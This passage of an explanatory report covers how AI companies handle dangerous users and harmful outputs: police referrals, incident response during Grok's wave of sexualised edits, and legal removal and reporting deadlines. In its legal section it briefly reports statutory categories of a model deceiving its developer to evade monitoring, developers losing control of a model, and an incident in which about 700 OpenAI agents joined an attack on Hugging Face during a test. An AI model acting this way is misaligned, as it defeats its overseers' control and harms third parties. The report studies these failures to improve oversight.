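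The San Francisco case also involved a conflict of interest, because the man had threatened the company that was judging him. Staff who feel at risk may see danger more readily than if the target were a stranger. An outside expert could review such cases when there is time.

Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who makes these decisions, how quickly, or by what standard. Users therefore can't know what would lead to a report, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic treats similar cases alike. Brinsa does not argue that the company should have stayed silent.

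### Ending conversations about violence

OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, which would give the company a response short of calling the police. Ending a chat could interrupt someone who spends hours rehearsing an attack, and temporarily pausing the account after several such chats would make it harder to start again. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is also working on notifying parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason.

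Ending the chat means the model can no longer try to calm the user down, and the user may continue with another chatbot whose operator knows nothing of the earlier conversation. The final message should therefore offer a crisis line and suggest talking to someone the user trusts. The software should also send the most serious of these conversations to a reviewer. Otherwise the service could repeat part of the Tumbler Ridge failure, in which the company cut off a user who might be dangerous and told nobody who could help.

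OpenAI has promised to update its Community Safety Report every six months. The report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not said which data. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered credible, how long each took, and how many attackers turned out to have used ChatGPT without OpenAI referring them. The last figure is important because a company could improve the first by referring only the most obvious cases.

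### Saving lives, privacy and trust

The case for calling the police more readily is that a missed attack can kill many people, while a wrong report does limited harm. The potential victims also have no say in the company's decision, whereas the user chose to type the messages.

Supporters of a duty to warn can point to Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go, but nobody warned the woman he later killed. A report to the police may therefore not be enough when the target is known.

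The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and is trained to assess the answers. A chatbot company may have only an email address and a few pages of text, and must use these to tell a plan from a story, a joke or an outburst. Because real attackers are rare among users, even a careful process could produce many false accusations.

A person wrongly reported to the police might lose a job or spend weeks in jail, and in some places an armed response could be deadly. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families.

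Users who have done nothing wrong may also change their behaviour. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might talk to a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell a person. If they expect the company to call the police, they may tell nobody and lose a chance to be persuaded to get help. Nobody has published a good measurement of how many people would react this way, and one would be hard to obtain because these people stay silent.

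The privacy objection is weakest when a user names a victim, has a weapon and intends to act soon, because few people would expect a company to keep that secret. The objection is much stronger when the only evidence is a disturbing conversation, so the test for when to call the police matters more than whether companies should ever do so. For suicidal users, asking for consent in advance, as with a trusted contact, can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and safety, but companies cannot make such an arrangement with someone who is planning to hurt others.

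### The NYU proposal applied to June 2025

NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a framework for cases in which a chatbot company sees private signs of violent planning before anyone has made a public threat or clearly broken the law. The title refers to the US numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services. The proposal separates what the company does itself from what it reports to the government:

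- Credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence lead to a referral after human review.
- For content that is concerning but not clearly illegal, the company has discretion over how to respond.
- When the case seems linked to a mental health crisis, 988 could provide support.

Companies would have to write, publish and follow a policy for how they escalate signs of violence. They would have no general duty to monitor users, and they would be judged on whether they had carried out their policy in good faith.

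The published facts about June 2025 do not clearly meet the proposal's standard for a referral.

| Requirement | What is known | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | Some employees feared real violence, but the company's leaders were not convinced | Disputed |
| Specific | The user described gun violence over several days; published accounts mention no stated target | Probably not |
| Imminent | The attack came about eight months later | Probably not |

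OpenAI would therefore probably have had discretion over the case and could have made the same decision without breaking the rules. The proposal sets a stricter test for referrals than OpenAI's current one, because it requires a specific threat, while OpenAI no longer requires a stated target. It would probably lead to fewer false accusations but miss more cases like this one.

A published policy could still have changed what happened next, because the company would have had to explain how it handles frightening cases that fall short of a referral. The policy could, for example, have required an outside expert to assess the conversations, which might have settled the disagreement among the employees. It could also have required a closer watch for new accounts after the ban, which might have uncovered the other account before the attack.

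The crisis line is a less certain remedy. A chatbot can show the number, but the user has to call it, and someone fixated on attacking others may not want to. Showing the number would probably have worked best before the ban, while ChatGPT could still encourage the user to call.

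## Responding when the service itself fails

Reviewers deal with a dangerous user by acting on that person's account. Acting on one account at a time is too slow when a fault lets anyone generate forbidden pictures, because new users will keep finding the fault. The company then has to change the service itself, often before anyone knows what caused the fault.

### The procedure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its guidance on computer security incidents in April 2025. In the new version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that companies once finished most responses within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Their examples all involve attackers, but their definition of an incident includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies,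 so most of the advice also applies when a generator makes illegal pictures for ordinary users.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the guidance to AI systems and counts harmful outputs and deepfakes as incidents. Together, the two documents support a procedure with seven steps:

1. **Detect.** Software alerts staff to an unusual pattern, or someone outside the company reports a problem.
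2. **Declare.** A member of staff compares the facts with written criteria and declares an incident.
3. **Assign a lead.** One person coordinates the work and tracks who is doing what.
4. **Contain.** Engineers limit the harm, for example by disabling a feature.
5. **Repair.** They find the cause and correct it.
6. **Restore.** Staff test the repair, reopen the service in stages and watch for new failures.
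7. **Review.** The team records what happened and what the company will change.

The steps overlap in practice. Engineers can look for the cause while a feature is off, and Nelson and colleagues advise sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them instead of waiting for recovery to finish.

### Containing a fault before repairing it

Ordinary software faults usually recur when someone repeats the same steps, but a generator can produce a different result each time from the same prompt. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Staff should therefore not dismiss a user's report just because they cannot reproduce the fault.

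Ordinary monitoring can miss the fault because a forbidden picture may arrive as quickly as any other and without an error message. Fixing the software also does not undo the harm, because nobody can recall a fake nude picture that strangers have downloaded.

Engineers can reverse a bad line of code within minutes, but a fault in what the model learned can take longer to fix because developers may have to collect examples, retrain the model and test it again. The first response therefore has to use tools that work without retraining.

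| Tool | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filter threshold | The filter already gives violations higher scores than harmless content | It blocks more harmless requests |
| Blocked prompts | Most of the misuse relies on a few phrases | It misses other wordings |
| Disabled feature | The harm is severe and comes from one feature | Harmless users lose the feature |
| Access for fewer users | The company needs to reduce the volume quickly | Everyone who keeps access can continue |
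| Regional limit | The content is illegal only in some countries | Misuse continues elsewhere |
| Earlier model | The fault arrived with an update | The earlier model's own faults return |

Engineers who go back to an earlier model also have to restore the probe trained on that model, which is easy to overlook. They should test the old model and its filters together before an emergency, to avoid replacing a faulty model with an unfiltered one.

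For example, the operator of a hypothetical photo-editing service might have to choose between tightening the filter's threshold and disabling a feature. Users request 10,000 edits of people an hour. Of these, 200 break the rules, and the filter catches half of those.

| Response | Forbidden edits released per hour | Harmless edits blocked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter threshold (80% recall, 10% false positive rate) | 40 | 980 |
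| Edits of people disabled | 0 | 9,800 |

If the repair takes 24 hours, the tighter threshold lets through 960 forbidden edits. That may be acceptable if they show mild gore, but if they are fake nude pictures of real people, the company should disable the edits.

Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how long a containment measure will last. Their examples are an emergency measure that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one for up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. The photo editor could switch off all editing for a few hours, then allow only edits of pictures without people until the repair is ready. Each measure needs an owner and an end date. Otherwise a temporary block may stay for months, or someone may lift it before the repair works.

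The NIST guidance also describes letting an attacker continue in an isolated system so that staff can watch, but warns that the delay can be dangerous. A company with good logs seldom needs to take this risk with a content fault, because engineers can close the public service and study saved requests on a separate copy.

### Severity levels and who decides

Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. A company needs incident levels that determine how fast it responds and who can authorise the response. The triggers and times in this table are examples, not a standard.

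| Level | Example of a trigger | Who decides on containment | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A reviewer confirms that the service generated a sexual image of a child | On-call incident lead, alone | 30 minutes |
| High | A filter stops running, or 20 people in a day report sexual edits of their photos | On-call incident lead, with the head of safety if available | 2 hours |
| Medium | A weekly test finds that the filter misses twice as much graphic violence as before | Product and safety managers | 2 working days |
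| Low | One mildly gory picture gets through, with no sign of a pattern | Reviewer | 1 week |

Time limits for responding to an incident should run from the first credible report. If they run from when someone declares an incident, a company can meet every limit by declaring late.

The two frameworks differ slightly on who can take a service offline. Nelson and colleagues note that senior leaders may keep the power to shut down critical services. In the Coalition's example, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and legal staff advise. For critical incidents, the on-call lead should be able to act first and inform executives afterwards. Thousands of harmful pictures could spread while the lead waits for an executive to respond, whereas a mistaken pause would leave users without one feature for a few hours. Executives may also be reluctant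 to switch off a popular feature.

Many app builders depend on another company's model, so their contract should specify who can disable the model and whom to call outside business hours. The Coalition makes the model's provider responsible for its basic safeguards and the app builder responsible for filtering within the app and detecting incidents. A builder who cannot change the model can still remove the button that sends requests to it.

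### Grok's sexualised edits

The release of photo editing in xAI's chatbot Grok shows how much the choice of containment matters. xAI owned the social network X, where users could ask Grok's account to alter someone's photo and the account would post the result publicly. Image editing launched on December 29, 2025, and on December 31 Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

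Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the total, an average of 200,000 a day, were sexualised images of women.

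The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified about 65% as sexualised and found 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling those shares up to all the images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Because the estimate for children rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, so its total includes pictures much milder than nudity. Neither estimate shows how many of the people had consented.

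X first responded at the start of January, when its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning may have deterred some users, but it did not change what Grok would generate, and the deepfakes kept appearing in large numbers for days. On January 5, the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting UK users.

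On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images, but it did not make the remaining ones any less harmful. Futurism, whose timeline dates the change to January 9, noted that subscribers could still undress people in pictures and that Grok's website still made such pictures for free. If X had disabled edits of people when Ofcom made contact, three days before X restricted the account, it could have prevented about 600,000 sexualised images of women, based on the average rate.

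Governments then acted more forcefully. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked either Grok or all of X around January 11; accounts differ on which. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026), and California's attorney general also began one.

On January 14, X announced its first restriction on the content itself, which *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* separates into two parts. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only where those images are illegal.

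The restriction on edits was the right kind of measure because it depended on the result, not on who asked. But the next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that it was not yet working. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The title of Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes another gap.

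X's restrictions were therefore more effective against one garment and one route to the generator than against the harm itself. Listing every place where users can reach a model would help a company avoid this mistake. For Grok, the list would have included the account on X, the app and the website, and staff could have checked each one before announcing that the restriction was in place.

### What happened after January

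Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician still accessible on Grok.com. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Deleting reported links helps the people in those pictures, but the company also has to search for similar ones. It should check when each picture was made to learn whether it failed to remove old ones or the generator is still producing new ones.

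A company cannot rely on a regulator to contain an incident. The official investigations into Grok have moved much more slowly than its images spread. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported in February that UK law limited Ofcom's ability to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, so Ofcom's case concerned their spread on X. The case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to focus on illegal content. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reported in December that the European Commission's investigation was also still under way.

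Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. They allege that Grok was deliberately given weaker safeguards to attract users. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, X replied that offenders had worked hard to get around its protections and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them. The courts have not yet ruled on the company's motives, but the claim of promptness is hard to accept because X took 16 days after launching the feature to announce a limit on undressing people that applied to paying users.

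Detecting the problem should not have taken long. A 14-fold rise in volume would set off almost any alarm. A rise can also just mean that a feature is popular, so someone has to look at the images. Based on the Center's figures, a trained reviewer who checked 600 random images would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one sexualised image of a child. At ten seconds per image, this would take less than two hours.

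Declaring an incident was probably the harder step. Harrison Dupré writes that Musk at first laughed at the altered images and praised X's growth. If a company's leaders do not see a problem, a response that needs their approval will not start. This is a strong reason to write the triggers down in advance and let the on-call lead act on them.

xAI also seems to have been poorly prepared. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could not keep even one person on duty around the clock. Vergnolle also found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them.

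### Pausing one likeness, and closing one gap

OpenAI faced a much narrower problem with Sora in October 2025. Its consent rules for living people did not cover historical figures, and some users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. At the request of King's estate, OpenAI stopped Sora from generating videos of him while it strengthened its safeguards. It also said that representatives of other historical figures could ask for those figures to be excluded.

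The pause stopped new videos of King and left the rest of Sora available, so it barely affected other users. It was a good choice for a fault that mainly concerned one recognisable person. But it did not protect other dead people until someone asked, and an estate with lawyers is more likely to ask than an ordinary family. The same approach would have failed for Grok because users could upload a photo of anyone, so X would have needed a list of every potential victim.

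Some faults are even quicker to fix. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult age could open some age-restricted pornography under specific conditions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that X made immediate changes once the regulator raised the issue. A faulty age gate is closer to an ordinary software fault, which engineers can fix without deciding what counts as revealing clothing or retraining a model.

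### Preserving the evidence

Containment can destroy information that engineers need for the repair. The Coalition recommends copying evidence before containment, including the model's parameters. In a critical incident, though, copying a large model first could allow hours of further harm. A company can avoid this delay by automatically saving each version of its model, filters and settings whenever it changes them. The on-call lead can then disable a feature immediately without losing that evidence.

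For each harmful output, staff should save the output, the prompt, any uploads, the account, the time and the versions in use, because they may not be able to recreate the output later. They should also save the filter's score, which is especially useful for locating the fault.

| What the log contains for a forbidden picture | Likely fault | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| No score | The check did not run | Restore the check, and hold back pictures whenever it fails |
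| A score below the threshold | The classifier missed the violation, or the threshold was too high | Retrain the classifier or lower the threshold |
| A score above the threshold | The software ignored the filter's decision | Correct the software |

Poor records also hamper the police. According to Harrison Dupré, NCMEC has said that xAI's reports of AI-generated CSAM almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless. A company may have to send thousands of reports during an incident, so it should have software that fills in the account and upload details automatically.

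Evidence from such an incident can include intimate pictures of the victims, so the incident lead should restrict access to it. For CSAM, the company can keep only what the law allows. It should exclude the incident's prompts and pictures from future training data, because a model trained on them could learn to repeat the harm.

### Telling the people affected

Nelson and colleagues separate formal notice to affected people from statements to the press. The distinction matters because the victims of a fake picture may not be customers and may not know that it exists. One woman whose photo Grok had altered found the result on X, where strangers could already have seen it, and publicly demanded that the company delete it.

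If an edit starts from a photo posted on the same platform, the company can usually notify the account that posted it. The notice should explain what happened, what the company has removed, how to report further copies and where to find support, but it should not include the picture. If the victim is a child, staff should ask the police or a child protection organisation whom to tell, since a parent or someone else in the household may have requested the edit.

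When the photo came from elsewhere, the company may have no way to identify the person. Running face recognition across the internet to find them would invade their privacy further. A public notice and a simple reporting form that does not require an account are better. The company can also calculate a perceptual hash for each confirmed picture and use it to remove copies and block new uploads of them.

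The first notice should go out as soon as staff have confirmed the picture, with an update later. Some companies will want to wait until they understand the cause, but a victim can ask other websites to remove the picture, or warn a school or employer, without knowing why the filter failed. The law may also set a deadline for removing the picture.

### Showing that a repair worked

The Coalition recommends trying to reproduce the original failure after a repair. Suppose a set of prompts produced forbidden pictures in 40% of attempts before the repair, and 20 new attempts produce none. If the failure rate were still 40%, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 27,000, so the repair almost certainly lowered the rate. The repair may still not be good enough, because a true failure rate as high as 14% could plausibly give 20 clean results.

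As with false positives, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If users made 100,000 such requests a day, the service could still release up to 100 forbidden pictures daily at that rate. Before testing, the company should decide what rate it will accept for this kind of harm.

Repeating only the original prompts is also too narrow a test, as Grok's leotards show. The test should vary the clothing, the wording, the language, and the sex and apparent age of the person, and it should cover every app and website that uses the model. It should also include harmless requests, such as a clothing shop editing photos of its own models. The law limits tests involving children, so staff should get advice before they begin, and should keep the generator from drawing anything while they check that the filter stops a request.

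Tests by outsiders can provide stronger evidence than the company's own tests. In February 2026, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Testers with ordinary accounts get the results that users get. The company could treat those accounts differently if it knew which ones they were, so it is better for testers to keep the accounts secret.

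When the repair passes, the company can reopen the feature to a small share of users. The trial has to last long enough to reveal a rare fault. If 1% of users make 1,000 relevant edits a day and the fault affects 0.1% of edits, the trial needs about three days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Staff or a separate guard model must check every edit during that time, or they could miss the failure. Engineers should keep the switch ready and use it again if a forbidden picture appears.

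The Coalition suggests holding the review within one to two weeks after the incident ends and focusing on causes instead of blame. The review should record how long the company took to detect the fault, declare an incident and contain it, because each delay needs a different fix. Slow detection may require better alarms, while a slow declaration may require clearer triggers or a lead with more authority. Each change needs an owner and a deadline.

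The Coalition also recommends drills every three months. In one of them, the on-call lead should switch off an image feature on a test copy of the service, at night and without help from the engineer who built it.

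## Legal deadlines for removal and reporting

A company may face a legal deadline while its engineers are still looking for the fault. Some laws set a fixed time to remove a picture, and others set one for reporting an incident to a government. The table lists the main deadlines. It leaves out CSAM reports to NCMEC, which have no fixed number of hours, and the yearly reports under California's SB 243, which no single incident triggers.

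| Law | Who is covered | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Public services that mainly host users' content, or that regularly make non-consensual intimate images available | A valid removal request | 48 hours | No report; the Federal Trade Commission enforces | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million per violation |
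| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | The same developers, if the model operates in New York | A finding that a critical safety incident occurred, or facts that make this a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
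| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Awareness of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from December 2, 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for some large-scale incidents | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Largely set by national law |
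| Online Safety Act (UK) | Services on which users share content | Awareness of illegal content | "Swiftly" | No report; Ofcom enforces | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The UK entry follows the act as Parliament passed it in 2023. In February 2026, the British government proposed a 48-hour limit for removing intimate images, so a company with UK users should check whether that limit is now in force.

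### The 48-hour removal rule

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the act's removal rules since May 19, 2026, about four months after the wave of Grok edits. According to FTC guidance for businesses, the rules cover real intimate photos and videos as well as "digital forgeries" made or altered with AI.

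The 48-hour removal period starts when the platform receives a valid request. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, identify the picture well enough for staff to find it, state that the person shown did not consent, and give contact details. The period does not start if staff find a picture before any request arrives, but there is no good reason to leave it up.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Perceptual hashes exceed this requirement because they also find slightly altered copies. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a number and to accept requests from people without an account. It also suggests sharing the hashes of removed pictures with StopNCII.org for adults or NCMEC's Take It Down service for minors, so that other platforms can block those pictures.

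Violations are easy to prove. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* explains that the FTC can check a website for the required notice, and that one complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows a valid request and a picture that is still online. If each missed request counted as one violation, a company that missed 200 could face penalties of up to $10.6 million.

### Whether a private generator is a covered platform

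A photo editor that returns each picture only to the user who requested it is not mainly a forum for users' content. But the Act also covers a public service that publishes, curates, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images "in the regular course of trade or business".

The FTC has applied the Act to some generators. In May 2026 it sent warnings to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude (FTC press release, 2026). According to the letter template (FTC, 2026), staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform and has failed to offer a removal process, but this is not a formal determination. The template does not specify which of the two tests the sites met, or whether they displayed pictures to anyone besides the user who made them.

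The letters are therefore good evidence that the FTC will pursue a company whose business is making fake nudes of people, but weak evidence about general image generators. The Act probably does not cover a generator with no feed, no sharing links and an effective ban on such pictures. A service's position is weaker if users can share results by link, because it then hosts the pictures for other people. It is also weaker if managers know that a broken filter is releasing thousands of fake nudes and keep the tool running, since a regulator could argue that the pictures have become part of the service's regular business.

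A company that stores users' pictures should offer a removal form even if its lawyers think the Act does not apply, because a form costs little compared with a dispute over these definitions.

### Why most filter failures start no clock in California or New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports of "critical safety incidents". The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds, and New York uses the same list:

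- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

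A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

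Few filter failures come close to this. Grok's sexualised edits harmed a great many people, but not in any of these ways. The attack in Tumbler Ridge would not have qualified either, because the known toll is below the limit and it involved none of the three listed kinds of conduct. Even if a biology filter failed for a day and a user obtained weapon instructions, the second category would not apply until harm occurred.

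The 24-hour rule is just as narrow. It applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a user's threat to attack a school does not trigger it. The company still decides whether to call the police under its own referral policy.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, a California emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the California, New York and Illinois laws required one. The fourth category is the most open to dispute because it requires no injury or damage.

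OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill.

When an incident qualifies, the two states' clocks can start at different times. Suppose that on Monday at 9 a.m. staff learn facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, but executives don't formally conclude this until Friday. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours also run from the time the developer learns such facts, so New York's report is due on Thursday at 9 a.m. California counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more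 room to argue that discovery came on Friday.

Both laws apply to companies that train very large models. A company that rents one for a homework app has no duty to report under either law. A smaller company that trains such a model must report, but the fines apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Anyone can also report voluntarily through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

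### The EU's broader definition and later dates

The EU counts much smaller harms as serious incidents. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a malfunction is a serious incident if it leads, even indirectly, to one death or to serious harm to one person's health. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as does an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

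The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. The amended Act delays the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some guidance, such as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, gives the original start date of August 2026, so companies may need to check when their guidance was published. An ordinary image generator is unlikely to count as high-risk even after the new dates.

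Article 55 is more likely to matter for a chatbot or generator built on a very large model. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026.

A voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within these times:

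| Result of the incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They also agree to send updates while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The EU Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so a fault that engineers find and fix before launch usually doesn't trigger a reporting deadline. California and New York cover incidents from internal use, but only if they are one of the four listed kinds. Both states' forms include a question about internal use.

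### One fault in New York, California and the EU

Suppose a company trains its own very large model and uses it in a photo editor with a public gallery. The company has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU code. On Friday, January 8, 2027, an update disables the nudity check, and users in New York, California and the EU begin making intimate images of real people. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a woman in New York finds an altered photo of herself in the gallery and files a valid removal request. Staff confirm the fault two hours later.

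| Duty | Does it apply? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, for the picture in the gallery | Yes, if the gallery makes the service mainly a forum for users' content | Wednesday, January 13, 9 a.m. |
| Take It Down Act, for pictures that users kept private | Probably not | None |
| SB 53 | No, because this is not a critical safety incident | None |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | None |
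| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly | January 26 under the code |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the editor is not a high-risk system and the rules have not started | None |

The first answer is not certain, because an editor with a small gallery might not be mainly a forum. The company should still remove the picture by Wednesday, since being wrong about the definition would hurt both the woman and the company.

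The Take It Down Act is federal, so a service has the same 48 hours to remove content after a request from a victim in California. A victim in France might not be able to rely on it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to handle notices of illegal content in a timely way but sets no deadline in hours. Using one request form and one 48-hour target for everyone is simpler than asking victims to prove where they live.

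If engineers find 3,000 similar pictures in the gallery, the 48-hour deadline applies only to those for which someone has filed a removal request. The company should still take them all down together, because most of the people pictured will not know the images exist.

The company needs a lawyer to determine whether it must report the incident under EU law. The incident could be reportable if the pictures seriously harmed a victim's health, or if the company or a user infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection rules. The scope of that wording is not settled. The company should prepare a report for January 26 while it takes legal advice, because waiting for a clear answer could use up the 15 days it has to report.

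Small changes to the facts would change the deadlines. If one picture showed a child, the company would have to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. If the fault led to a victim's death and the company learned of this on January 11, the code's deadline would become January 21. Without the gallery or another way to share pictures, the Take It Down Act would probably not apply, and the company might have no fixed deadline in the United States.

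### Whether short deadlines help

The case for a short removal deadline is strong, because a picture may spread to a dozen other sites while the victim waits two weeks for a decision.

However, the penalties give companies a reason to remove almost anything that someone reports. An expert whom CyberScoop interviewed raised this concern, and the formula for setting a filter's threshold shows how large the effect could be. Suppose wrongly removing a picture costs the company $50 in staff time and lost business, while ignoring a valid request costs the full penalty. A company that considered only its own costs would remove the picture whenever the chance that the request was valid exceeded:

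50 ÷ (50 + 53,088) ≈ 0.09%

A platform would therefore comply with a removal request even if it thought that 998 out of 1,000 such requests were false. The Act adds to this imbalance by protecting platforms from liability when they follow the process and remove a picture that turns out to be lawful, as ZwillGen notes. Someone could use the form to suppress a satirical cartoon or a performer's own work, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting.

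A company can reduce this harm and still meet the deadline. Staff can hide a reported picture immediately, review it within the 48 hours, and restore it if it plainly shows nothing intimate. They can also let the person who posted it appeal. A picture hidden by mistake is usually unavailable for only a few hours, but a fake nude left online for that long can do lasting damage.

LawAI argues that mandatory reporting to governments narrows the gap between what companies and governments know about AI's risks, and that companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. A short reporting deadline could also let officials warn other developers with the same weakness sooner.

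The objection to a 72-hour deadline is that a company may know very little by then, and may assign its best engineers to write the report when they should be containing the fault. The second problem is small in California and New York, where someone who is not repairing the fault could complete the form in an hour. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

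Reports with too little detail are the more serious problem. Both states let a developer amend its report when it learns more, but neither requires it to, so a company could send one vague paragraph and never explain the cause. Ziosi (2026) concludes in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The EU code's approach of a short first report followed by a fuller one would help more than extending the first deadline.

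A 72-hour deadline would not help with events that the law leaves out. California received no mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack because the state did not consider it a critical safety incident.
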